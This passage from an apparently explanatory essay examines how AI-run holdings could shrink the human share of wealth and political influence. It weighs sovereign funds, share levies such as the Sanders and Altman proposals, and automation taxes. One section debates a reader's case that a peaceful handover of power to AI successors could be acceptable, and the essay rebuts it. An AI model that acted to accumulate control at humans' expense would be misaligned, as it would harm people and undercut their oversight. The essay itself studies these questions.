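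Averages also don't show how wealth is distributed. People as a group could be 81 times richer while a dispatcher with no savings couldn't afford her rent because land prices had risen.

### Influence without work

Political influence depends more plainly on relative shares. If two sides spend money to win a vote in parliament, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending, people's chance falls from 90% to 10% by year 88, even though they spend 81 times as much as they did at the start. Real politics is less crude than this, and a rich minority can still lose an election to a poor majority.

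Kulveit and colleagues think elections matter less than they appear to. States have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and the need for an educated workforce and a willing army pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights. They cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that investment in education helped turn into democracies two generations later. Even collecting taxes and keeping order require most people to cooperate voluntarily. A state that got its revenue from automated firms and its security from automated weapons would need none of this from its citizens.

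On this account, political influence depends more on people's usefulness than on their wealth. Usefulness could collapse in a decade or two, as in the example of 50% growth in the AI workforce, while people still held most of the wealth on paper. The calculations of the human share of wealth all assume that courts enforce property rights, but a government that no longer needed its citizens might tax their savings heavily or let others take them. The loss of usefulness could therefore reduce people's share of wealth as well.

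The historical evidence is mixed. Governments that live off oil money often neglect their citizens, but Norway got rich from oil and stayed a democracy. Its institutions were strong before the money arrived. People would therefore have a better chance of keeping their influence if they secured their legal position while employers and armies still need them.

Culture offers a gentler example of relative loss. Kulveit and colleagues compare people's possible future with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors did, but whose cultures have little influence in the states around them. People can live well in that position, so it isn't purely a decline. But these peoples also lost most of their land in the process, largely through force and broken treaties, and a weak party can't prevent that kind of absolute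 loss.

### Whether a small human share would be bad

One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* thought that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing, and compared it to the industrial revolution, when the aristocracy lost much of its influence. Few people regret this now, because the economy grew, so individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse than before, and because most of the people who gained power at their expense were no less important than they were.

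The second, more challenging reason is that AI systems could turn out to be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. A world full of thriving AI systems would then contain a great deal of good even if people owned only a small part of it. The reader saw no principled reason to draw the moral line between biological and silicon minds, and thought a line between minds that can feel and minds that can't was much easier to defend. Most parents are glad when their children become independent and pursue their own aims, and the reader thought we might feel the same about AI systems if they did so peacefully and lawfully.

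Another reader doubted that it would stay peaceful and lawful, and asked what people could offer in trade to AI systems that did almost everything better. The first reader replied that people would have property to trade, just as pensioners live on their savings in a society that could easily overpower them. The other asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could ever have established a law that kept people out of their habitat, and suggested that if AI systems earned higher returns on capital than people did, they would eventually own all of it.

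If AI systems earn a better return than people, and people spend at least as large a part of their wealth as the AI systems do, the human share of wealth will shrink toward zero. This would not make people poor unless the prices of scarce things rose faster than human wealth. The dispute over whether the fall is a loss is therefore mostly about land, energy and law. The history of aristocracies doesn't settle it, because groups that could no longer rely on their own strength fared differently. Many British families kept their estates and titles long after they had lost their power, while the Russian nobility lost its land within months of the revolution.

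The moral argument depends on whether the AI systems can feel, which nobody knows. If they feel nothing, the 90% of wealth that they control after 88 years benefits nobody, and Kulveit and colleagues are right to describe a thriving economy of incomprehensible calculations as an enormous loss of human potential. If they can feel, much also depends on what their lives are like. An AI system could be conscious and miserable, or want things that neither it nor anyone else enjoys.

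The comparison with children is also weaker than it sounds. Parents have twenty years to pass on their language, many of their values and usually some affection. An AI system whose goals arose by accident during training, and that nobody has looked after, is more like a stranger who inherits the house. Some such systems would make excellent successors, but most of us would want to know what they were like first.

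Even someone who would welcome such heirs has a reason to want the human share to fall slowly, because the fall would be hard to reverse. If AI-run holdings earn the same return as people's and none of it is spent, people can keep their share from falling by spending nothing either. To win any of it back, they would need a higher return than the AI systems or a transfer that somebody had the power to enforce. People who still held 80% could later decide that AI systems deserved more and give it to them, but people who regretted falling to 10% would depend on the AI systems to return some.

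## Collective human ownership

People who have fallen behind AI-run holdings would need a transfer to catch up, and a government could transfer part of those holdings. Under collective human ownership, a fund owns productive assets such as company shares on behalf of everyone in a country, or everyone alive in the most ambitious versions, and distributes some of the proceeds. A dispatcher with no savings would then have an income even if nobody wanted to hire her.

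Many governments already own investment funds, known as sovereign wealth funds. The consultancy PwC estimates that these funds hold about $15.2 trillion, according to George's *Public funds ploughing cash into AI will own megatrends shaping economy*.

### Why a single stake runs down

Suppose a government puts half of all productive assets into a fund and leaves the other half in AI-run holdings that earn the same return and reinvest all of it. If the fund pays out 5% of its assets each year, its share of the total falls to 27% after 20 years and 10% after 44, as it would for any owner who spent at that rate. If the return is above 5%, the payments still rise every year, so voters may see little reason to act until the fund owns only a small share.

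The fund could stop the decline by paying out nothing, but then it would be no use to the dispatcher. It needs a steady supply of new assets instead.

### What a yearly levy does

Suppose every company must issue new shares each year equal to a fraction t of its existing shares, and give them to the fund. If a company has 1,000 shares, of which the fund owns 400 and AI-run holdings own 600, a 2.5% levy gives the fund 25 new shares. The fund then owns 425 of 1,025 shares, or 41.5%. It gains about 1.5 percentage points, which is 2.5% of the 60% it didn't own. If f is the fund's share, the levy raises f by about t(1 − f) a year.

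Payouts pull the other way. If the fund holds 400 out of a total wealth of 1,000 and people spend 5% of that, the fund has 380 out of 980, or 38.8%. It loses about 1.2 points, which is 5% × 40% × 60%. In general, paying out a fraction p lowers f by pf(1 − f) a year. Together, the two effects give

rate of change of f = t(1 − f) − pf(1 − f) = (1 − f)(t − pf).

The return cancels out, as it did for individual owners. The fund's share, f, stops changing when pf equals t, so it settles at t/p. Below that level the share rises, because the levy brings in more than the payouts remove, and above it the share falls. If p is 5%, a levy of 2.5% holds the fund's share at 50% and a levy of 4.5% holds it at 90%. If t is at least as large as p, the share keeps rising towards 100%.

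| Fund's share at the start | Yearly levy | After 20 years | After 44 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 27% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 2.5% | 28% | 40% | 50% |
| 0% | 4.5% | 46% | 64% | 90% |

With a levy alone, a fund that starts with nothing needs decades to approach its final share. A one-off stake can bring people's share to 50% at once, and a levy can then keep it there.

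The payout matters as much as the levy. If a parliament raised p from 5% to 10% and left the levy at 2.5%, the fund's share would gradually fall from 50% to 25%. The fund also has to match other investors' returns. With p at 5%, if AI-run holdings earned two percentage points more than the fund, its share would settle at 2.5/7, or 36%. That could easily happen if the levy missed the newest and fastest-growing companies, so it matters whether a scheme covers firms that don't exist yet.

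### Funds that live on oil

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has directed at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and related income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The fund holds over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, according to the summary of a recent Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The state now draws about 5% of the fund's average value each year, mostly to pay for ordinary government. Each resident's dividend in 2025 was $1,000.

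Norway puts its government's net oil income into a fund that invests only abroad, and governments aim to spend no more than about 3% of the fund a year. The central bank's investment arm votes the fund's shares but may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any one company. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke value the fund at $2.2 trillion, or roughly $390,000 per Norwegian, and note that it now contributes more to the budget than oil does.

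With p at 3%, a 1.5% levy would be enough to hold a 50% share. But each fund receives part of one industry's income, which will end when the oil runs out, rather than a levy on the world's capital.

### Two early proposals for AI

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, in which an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits for the benefit of humanity if they ever became enormous. The share would depend on how large the profits were relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In their example, a company would give nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% of the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the portion between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A company that earned 5% of world product would owe about 0.8% of world product, or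 16% of its profits.

The promise costs a company little to make, because it applies only to companies that earn more than 0.1% of world product in a year. That is more than $100 billion, which only a handful of companies have ever earned. The promise is a contract, so it could still bind a company whose owners later regretted it. But it suits a world in which one company wins. In a multipolar world, 500 AI-run companies could each earn 0.09% of world product, 45% in total, and owe nothing.

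Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed something much closer to the levy in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. A national fund would distribute both to every adult citizen. Altman thought the payments could reach about $13,500 a year within a decade. The land tax is a useful addition, since people with a shrinking share of wealth would probably lose more in land than in anything else.

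Altman's proposed annual tax of 2.5%, paid in company shares, would eventually give citizens half of the companies that paid it if they sold 5% of their shares each year and spent the proceeds. But individuals would own the shares and could sell them faster. If they did the same with half of their shares each year, their stake would settle at 5% (2.5% divided by 50%). Some people therefore want shares that nobody can sell.

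### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump called for an American sovereign wealth fund in an executive order in February 2025. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, cites Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who points out that no formal fund exists and that a president can't create one by executive order. The government has instead bought stakes in individual companies, including nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion.

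In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that could invest in both AI companies and the firms that adopt AI, but it left open how to finance the fund, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. By July, the company was in talks to give the government a 5% stake in itself, then worth nearly $43 billion, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Altman wanted rival companies to give the same share, though none had said they would.

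Hill and Menke estimate that a 5% stake in each of six large companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, would be worth about $800 billion. If the Treasury sold a tenth of the original shares each year while prices rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade and then have no shares left. A one-time 5% stake equals only two years of the levy Altman proposed in 2021.

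The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would require each large AI company to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of the company. The requirement would apply to any company whose yearly receipts from AI pass $200 million, including those that cross that threshold later. Each company would give up the half stake only once, but it couldn't dilute the stake afterwards, because it would have to give the fund as many new shares as it issued to investors or staff.

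*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, puts the initial payment at more than $1,000 a person each year. That would use the entire 5% payout, about $350 billion, although the bill also lists health care, education and housing as uses for the money. The office also says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. This is misleading, because a fund that owns half of a company bears half of any loss. The claim is true only in the sense that taxpayers wouldn't have paid for the shares.

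The bill doesn't allow payouts to require the sale of any shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and a company that reinvests all its profits to compete pays none.

The rule on new shares works partly like a levy. If an AI-run holding uses its dividends to buy new shares in a covered company, the fund gets the same number of shares. But the holding can instead buy farmland or copper mines, which the bill doesn't cover. The fund could therefore keep half of every AI company forever while AI companies became a smaller part of what AI-run holdings own.

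Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026) found no evidence that the bill would pass soon. Other politicians have been vaguer. WTOP News' *Newsom urges a national ‘billionaires’ tax’ while fighting one in California* (2026) reports that Gavin Newsom, California's governor, wants a national fund with "a major stake in the new economy". Trump has discussed voluntary stakes with AI companies, and his latest answer on the subject was "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

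Hill and Menke would rather have the Treasury buy shares with borrowed money. It would sell an extra $200 billion of bonds every month for ten years, buy a fifth of the main American share indices, and later repay the bonds by selling some of the shares. They expect $21 trillion to remain, yielding $2.1 trillion a year. After interest on the bonds, the remainder would probably be closer to $9 trillion. The plan would also pay out 10% a year, their entire expected return. The fund would keep its value in dollars, but it would halve every seven years relative to holdings that earn 10% and reinvest it all.

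| Scheme | What goes in | New companies | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | a recurring share of mineral income | any that extract the state's oil | managers under trustees whom the governor appoints |
| Norway | recurring net oil income | the fund can buy their shares once they list | the central bank's investment arm |
| Windfall Clause | a recurring part of very large profits | only those that sign | nobody, because the fund receives money |
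| Altman, 2021 | 2.5% a year, in shares and land tax | all above a certain size | presumably the citizens who receive them |
| Altman, 2026 | 5% once | only those that agree | undecided |
| Sanders | 50% once, plus half of later share issues | all above $200 million in AI receipts | a public commission |
| Hill and Menke | shares that the Treasury buys over ten years | those that join an index | presumably the index funds' managers |

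Of these, only Altman's 2021 plan is a recurring levy on company value that covers new companies, and it would have distributed the shares instead of keeping them in the fund.

### Whether the owners would be in control

A fund can own half of a company without controlling any of it. If a public fund's trustees stopped understanding the reports they received, AI would be running the fund's holdings even though the public still owned them. Ownership and control are already separate in some U.S. government holdings. The government's Intel stake came with no board seats, while its "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto plant closures but isn't an ordinary stake in the company.

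Under Sanders's proposal, the president would appoint seven commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose directors, who could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit without breaching their legal duties. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months.

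Seven people would then oversee every large developer, data centre operator, chipmaker and robot maker in the country, and would surely rely on AI advisers. Still, someone who owns half a company has much more reason to read its accounts than someone who owns a thousandth, and can afford to hire staff to do it.

Such an owner could also solve the problem that defeated Critch's boards, each of which dropped its meetings because its rival might do the same. A fund with half the votes in both companies could insist that both keep their meetings. But Sanders's bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in ways that coordinate how competitors compete, and a joint decision to automate more slowly might well count as coordination. The ban would stop the fund from using its most valuable power, though it has a good purpose, since a fund that owned half of every company would profit if they all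 raised their prices.

Hill and Menke prefer index funds because they would keep the government from interfering in individual companies. Norway similarly holds small stakes in thousands of foreign firms. Both arrangements could protect people's share of wealth, but they would do little to keep decisions in human hands.

DeHaven mainly objects that the government can't neutrally regulate companies it partly owns, since it also buys from them, taxes them and can prosecute them. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that this would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want the arrangement partly as insurance against regulation. Citizens could have a conflict of interest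 too. If each received $1,000 a year from AI companies, and more as the companies grew, many would vote against anything that slowed displacement.

The conflict of interest is worst when the government's stake is small and passive, because the government then has a reason to protect the companies but no power to restrain them. A fund that owned part of everything, including the firms that AI companies hurt, would have less reason to side with the AI companies. Unlike typical shareholders, its beneficiaries would also bear the pollution and the lost wages. But those harms wouldn't show up in the fund's returns, so its commissioners would have to weigh them deliberately, as Sanders's bill would allow.

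### Who might raid the fund

Alaska has shown how a government can cut its citizens' payments without touching the fund's principal. For decades, a formula set the dividend. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a state budget deficit, the governor vetoed about half of it, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators had to approve the money annually, like other spending. The dividend has since depended on yearly political bargaining. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

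Regular payments win a fund some defenders. In 1999 Alaskans voted by about five to one against letting the government spend some of the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings. But voters may be less careful when they would benefit themselves. Altman worried that citizens would keep voting themselves more money, and suggested a constitutional amendment to limit the tax. The payout needs a limit at least as much, because a higher tax raises the fund's share while a higher payout lowers it.

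Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to bail out AI companies, and lets the president dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These rules are sensible, but a later Congress could repeal them. The principal of Alaska's fund is safer because voters would have to amend the state constitution to let legislators spend it.

### Whether the levy would discourage investment

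A levy of 2.5% on an asset that earns 10% takes a quarter of its owner's return. If the asset earns 3%, the levy takes five sixths. The levy therefore makes some investments no longer worthwhile and gives owners a reason to move elsewhere. Newsom argues that only the federal government should tax billionaires, who he says "can, and do" leave states that tax them. Owners can also leave the country, so Sanders's bill would keep taxing companies that moved abroad if people in the United States still managed them or if most of their shareholders stayed the same.

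The levy could still be worth its cost. In the example with a 50% fund and a 2.5% levy, the fund would grow faster than one that received a single stake and no levy, as long as the levy reduced the return on everything by less than 2.5 percentage points. If the return fell from 10% to 9%, a fund that started with 50 units would have about 870 after 44 years, compared with about 450 without the levy, although the economy as a whole would be poorer with the levy. If the return fell by more than 2.5 points, people would own a larger share of the economy but have less money.

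Sanders's design would also discourage companies from selling shares to pay for investment. Imagine a company worth 1,000, half of which belongs to the fund, that sells new shares for 100 to build a data centre. If the company is then worth 1,100, the fund must own 550 and the new investors need 100, so the earlier private owners are left with 450, down from 500. They break even only if the data centre adds 200 to the company's value, twice what it cost. The company would do better to borrow the money, but heavy borrowing makes bankruptcy more likely. The $200 million threshold creates another problem, because the owners of a company just below it could lose half the value of their shares if the company grew slightly. A levy that rose gradually with size would avoid both problems.

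The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. DeHaven's comparison with Alaska and Norway also matters to whether the transfer is fair, since those governments owned or controlled the oil before they put the proceeds in a fund. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because developers trained their models on centuries of other people's books, art and code. This is a good reason to give the public something, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be 50%, and it applies more clearly to a chatbot than to a chip factory.

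### People in countries without AI companies

Sanders's argument from training data also implies that the fund should pay people outside the United States, since many of the people who wrote those books and that code were not American. His bill gives Americans over $1,000 each and everyone else nothing. If the fund shared its $350 billion a year among everyone alive, each person would get about $43.

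Some foreigners would even lose money, because each company would issue new shares to the fund, halving every existing shareholder's stake. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in most of the world's large listed companies, so Norwegians would pay for part of the American dividend.

Countries without AI companies can buy shares in foreign ones, as Norway did with its oil money. State investors put about $66 billion into AI and digitisation in 2025, mostly in the United States, according to George. That is less than 1% of what Sanders's fund would hold. The ten largest sovereign and public pension funds own about 41% of the assets held by all such funds, while a poor country with no oil and little tax revenue could buy few shares.

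Governments can also charge AI companies for access. Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, agreed in principle with Sanders's idea and ordered a study of a Malaysian fund, though the government hasn't explained how it would finance one. Malaysia already sets conditions for foreign investors. Google, for example, must spend 600 million ringgit on water supplies as part of a $15 billion investment. Malaysia can require this because Google wants to build there. A country without cheap power or a large market would get less.

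The Windfall Clause is the only one of these schemes that would pay people regardless of where they live, and it depends on companies choosing to sign. The Decoder quotes OpenAI as saying that the solutions "must ultimately be global", although OpenAI's April paper is mostly about the United States. A national fund could set aside part of its payout for foreigners, but the politicians who run it would answer to voters who wanted that money for themselves.

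## Taxes on automation

A tax on automation could change whether a haulier replaces his dispatchers, while a public fund changes who gets the profit after he has replaced them.

The usual economic case for such a tax is based on externalities, which are costs that fall on others. Suppose a tannery saves 100 for every tonne of waste it dumps in a river, and each tonne costs the fishermen downstream 150 in lost catch. The tannery keeps dumping, although it and the fishermen together lose 50 a tonne. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging for the damage. A Pigouvian tax equals the cost that a choice imposes on others, so the tannery would pay 150 a tonne and find it cheaper to treat its waste.

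If a tonne did only 60 of damage, the tannery would pay the 60 and carry on tipping. The tax would still be working as intended, since tipping would then save more than it destroyed. A Pigouvian tax on automation would likewise let firms replace people whenever the saving exceeded the harm, so its effects would depend heavily on whose harm the government counts.

### How rivals automate more than suits them

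*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts with the harm that firms do to one another through layoffs. Laid-off workers spend less, and most of the lost sales would have gone to their former employer's rivals.

In the model, N identical firms sell to the same customers. A firm saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI, on each task it hands to AI. Each automated task also reduces the whole sector's sales by ℓ, which depends on how much of their pay workers spend in the sector and how much lost pay they recover through new jobs or benefits. Tasks get harder to automate as a firm automates more of them, so a firm that has automated a fraction α of its tasks pays an integration cost of kα to fit AI into the next one.

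A firm keeps the whole saving but bears only its own share of the lost sales, which is ℓ/N. It automates until the next task would cost more to integrate than it gains:

competitive rate = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms chose together, they would count all the lost sales:

joint optimum = (s − ℓ) / k

The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is the over-automation gap.

In one of the paper's illustrations, the wage is 1 and AI does a task for 0.30, so s is 0.70. Workers spend half their pay in the sector and recover 30% of any pay they lose, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. With seven firms and k equal to 1, each firm bears only a seventh of ℓ, or 0.05, and automates 65% of its tasks, although the firms would jointly do best at 35%.

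| Who chooses | Tasks automated | Profit per task, compared with no automation | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody automates | 0% | 0 | 1.000 |
| Seven firms choose together | 35% | +0.061 | 0.755 |
| Seven firms compete | 65% | +0.016 | 0.545 |

Competition costs owners about three quarters of their potential gains from AI, and workers more than a quarter of the income they would otherwise have kept. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N), here 0.30 per automated task, charges each firm for the sales its six rivals lose when it automates. The tax cuts the firm's saving per task from 0.70 to 0.40, so it stops after automating 35% of its tasks. If the government returned the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums, each would earn the same profit as at the joint optimum. Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the money on the people who lost their jobs.

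The gap disappears when a firm has no rivals, because a monopolist bears the full loss of sales caused by its own layoffs. It automates 35% without a tax, while two competing firms would automate 52.5% and a hundred would automate almost 70%. Competition between firms that use AI systems therefore widens the gap, even though rivalry between the systems themselves may help to stop a conspiracy.

The trap is clearest when AI costs nothing to integrate. Suppose there are seven firms, and automating a task saves the firm that does it 0.3 but reduces sales across all seven by 0.5. Together the firms lose 0.2 on every task they automate. But the firm that automates a task loses only about 0.07 in sales itself, so each firm automates everything, whatever the others do. Critch's boards faced the same prisoner's dilemma when they dropped their meetings because their rivals could drop theirs.

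### Why other remedies leave the gap open

Falk and Tsoukalas put several popular remedies into the same model. The table applies their formulas to the example with seven firms.

| Remedy | Rate when firms compete | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income, or a tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
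| Severance pay of 0.2 per automated task | 46% | 25% |
| Three of the seven firms make a pact | 55% in the pact, 65% outside | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 90% of their pay | 69% | 65% |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income adds the same amount to the sector's sales however much a firm automates, so it gives no firm a reason to stop. It could widen the gap if higher sales attracted new firms, because each firm would then bear a smaller share of the loss it caused. A tax on profits also fails, because the choice that gives an owner the highest profit before a 40% tax also gives him the highest profit after it.

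Worker equity does slightly better. Workers spend part of their dividends in the sector, so when layoffs cut sales, dividends fall and sales fall again. Each firm therefore bears a little more of the damage its layoffs cause. But no firm would voluntarily share its profits to gain from this spending, since workers would spend only half of each unit they received in the sector, and six sevenths of that half would go to rivals.

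Workers could instead bargain with their employer, perhaps through the kind of personal AI representative that Kulveit and colleagues recommend. They might win severance pay, which would make automation less profitable and help them directly. But the representative of a dispatcher who still has her job has no basis for negotiating with a rival haulier whose layoffs are reducing her employer's sales. Her employer bears that loss and can't stop the rival either.

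The remaining option is a pact between firms to limit automation. In the example, each member of a three-firm pact gains 0.021 per task compared with no automation, while each of the four firms outside gains 0.031 because it benefits from the members' restraint without limiting its own automation. A member that secretly went back to 65% automation would gain 0.026. Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't see how far their rivals have automated, and can't undo a rival's investment once they find out. Loyal AI agents could perhaps check that members complied, but the firms outside would still have no reason to join.

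Besides the tax, only retraining nearly closes the gap. It does so by making automation less harmful, which leads firms to automate more. If displaced workers ended up better paid than before, automation would raise the sector's sales. Competing firms would then automate too little, so the right policy would be a subsidy. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this is common, because past layoffs left many workers with large, lasting losses of earnings.

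They regard basic income as a complement to the tax, and it would still put a floor under what people can spend. The remedies in the table fail specifically at making each firm count the sales it costs its rivals.

### Why better AI needs a higher tax

In the model, more productive AI widens the gap. Suppose an AI system does a task for the same 0.30 but produces 10% more than a person would. Each firm then has another reason to automate, because producing more than its rivals would win it a larger share of the sector's sales. But every firm has the same incentive, so their shares end up equal, and customers spend no more in total than before.

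In the paper's illustration, outside customers spend 10 in total. If each firm's wage bill starts at 1, the competitive automation rate rises from 65% to about 78%, while the joint optimum stays at 35%. The tax must rise from 0.30 to about 0.45 to cancel the extra motive to automate.

Falk and Tsoukalas measure losses in money. When firms produce more for the same total spending, prices fall and each unit of money buys more, so a worker who loses income in the table may or may not be able to buy as much as before. The losses therefore don't show that better AI makes people poorer overall.

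Falling wages don't close the gap either. As workers become cheaper, firms have less reason to replace them, and at a wage of 0.30 they would have none. But workers would then keep their jobs at less than a third of their old pay.

### Where the missing money goes

The blog post *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* raises an objection that also applies to Falk and Tsoukalas, though it was written in reply to an essay from Citrini Research. All output is income to somebody. If labour's share of income fell from 56% to 46%, the other ten points would go to the owners of capital, who would consume some of that income and save the rest, and those savings would pay for investment.

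In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms would still automate 61% if owners spent half of their profits in the same sector, because most of that spending would go to rivals. But owners can also spend outside the sector. If they build data centres, builders and chipmakers gain sales that a model with one sector leaves out, which would make the real problem smaller. The model also leaves out the cafés and cinemas that lose customers when hauliers lay people off, and Falk and Tsoukalas think this makes the real problem larger than in their model. The 30-point gap is an illustration, not an estimate for a real economy.

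Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, avoid the difficulty by modelling a local market where the money that automation saves goes to distant AI companies and shareholders, who spend it elsewhere. Banerjee and Wang treat Falk and Tsoukalas's result as a special case in which a firm profits from automating whatever other firms do, and focus on markets where it profits only if enough others automate too.

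In an example with invented numbers, each firm in a town pays a full team 100 and could save 70 by automating. The town's customers spend 50 that doesn't depend on local wages, plus half of what the firms pay their staff. For each unit that customers spend, a firm with a full team earns 0.8 more than an automated one, because people will pay extra for personal service. If every firm keeps its team, customers spend 100, so a team brings in an extra 80, which is more than the 70 a firm would save by automating. If every firm has automated, customers spend only 65, so a team would bring in an extra 52, which is less than the 70 it would add to costs, and no firm wants to rebuild one.

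The town can therefore stay in either condition, depending on whether about 64% of firms have full teams. Banerjee and Wang show that the same thing can happen when wages fall after layoffs, as long as the fall doesn't make teams cheap enough to offset the lost spending. Firms that expect others to automate may also do so first, even in a town where most firms still employ people.

A tax of 10 on automated firms would do nothing for a town that had already automated, since 52 plus 10 is still less than 70. A tax of 20 would persuade firms to rebuild their teams, and most of it could later end. Banerjee and Wang recommend a Pigouvian charge plus a temporary extra push, which should last until pessimism can no longer set off new layoffs. In this town a pact might also hold without a tax, because a firm that expects its rivals to keep their teams does best by keeping its own. Whether a trade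 needs a permanent tax therefore depends on whether its customers will pay enough for human service.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which wages, savings and returns on capital adjust together. Automation lowers consumption when it mostly displaces low-skilled workers, makes retraining harder, wears out old equipment and enriches a few owners. It raises consumption when productivity gains are larger and more households share in the proceeds. The size and direction of the effect therefore depend heavily on who owns the machines. Bayraktar chose the unfavourable assumptions as a stress test, and a rough comparison with American data puts the current economy near the boundary between the two cases.

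Falk and Tsoukalas say their theory would be supported if profits fell while firms laid off large numbers of people, most of all in industries with many small competitors, such as customer support. Under ordinary theories, cheaper technology raises profits. Falk and Tsoukalas concede that layoffs aren't yet large enough for the effect to be visible.

The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues that entry-level jobs have grown where AI helps people with their work (Fortune, 2026). The article contrasts this with the view of the economist Anton Korinek, who thinks that if companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution". If a16z is right, displaced workers will recover most of their pay, and a tax on automation should be small or even negative.

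### What the tax would do for human shares

Even if Falk and Tsoukalas are right about the gap and a government sets the tax perfectly, AI still does 35% of the tasks in the example and workers' income falls by about a quarter.

The joint optimum also rises as AI becomes easier to use. If the integration cost fell from 1 to 0.35, the seven firms would do best together by automating everything, and with a tax of 0.30 they would. If the AI became cheaper, raising s to 0.95, the joint optimum would rise to 60% and the correct tax would stay at 0.30. The tax slows displacement and, like the tannery's, allows it whenever the firms gain more than they lose. It can't maintain the human share of income from work once AI does nearly everything cheaply.

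The correct tax is also lowest in the case that most worries Kulveit and colleagues. Firms automate more than the joint optimum only because the workers they displace were also customers. Suppose a sector sells mainly to AI-run firms, and workers spend only 5% of their pay there instead of half. Then ℓ is 0.035, the firms automate 69.5% of tasks against a joint optimum of 66.5%, and the correct tax is 0.03. If workers buy nothing from the sector, the gap and the tax are both zero. The firms automate 70% of tasks, and no firm harms another.

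Layoffs by firms that supply automated industries would still hurt firms that sell to people. But consumer firms would make up a shrinking share of an economy in which machines mostly supplied machines, so a Pigouvian tax on lost sales would have less and less damage to charge for. People could lose almost all their income from work without hurting the business of firms that mined copper for chip factories.

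The harm to the workers themselves remains. Falk and Tsoukalas calculate the best rate of automation for a government that cares about workers' income as well as profits. If the government values a unit of workers' income a quarter as much as a unit of profit, it should raise the tax by a quarter of the pay that each displaced worker permanently loses. In the example, this adds 0.25 × 0.7, or 0.175, to the tax and cuts the best rate of automation from 35% to 17.5%. If the government values workers' income half as much as profit, the best rate is zero.

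This addition doesn't depend on what workers buy. In the sector that sells only to machines, it would still reduce automation from 70% to 52.5%. So there is a case for taxing automation in an economy of AI-run firms, but it rests on fairness instead of waste, and it would be much harder to win politically. In Falk and Tsoukalas's main example, the tax makes everyone richer, including the owners. It would not make the owners of the copper mine richer, and by then workers would have less money and less bargaining power to insist on it.

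A tax on each automated task wouldn't directly change the human share of wealth. AI-run holdings that paid the same tax would all keep reinvesting what was left, while people would spend part of theirs.

### A robot tax that falls to zero

The best-known academic case for taxing robots is about inequality, not lost sales. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) considers workers in routine jobs who chose their occupations long ago and can't switch. Cheaper robots lower these workers' pay. A tax on robots raises it, which gives the government a way to help them in addition to the income tax.

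Younger workers can anticipate automation and choose other careers, so the need for a robot tax ends when the older generation retires. In calculations reported by VoxEU, the best tax rate is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that.

These numbers are small. In Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, automating a task costs 0.30, so a tax of 0.30 doubles that cost. The two results don't directly conflict, because one is calculated for the American economy and the other uses invented figures, and they address different harms. Falk and Tsoukalas expect their tax to shrink as displaced workers retrain and new occupations appear.

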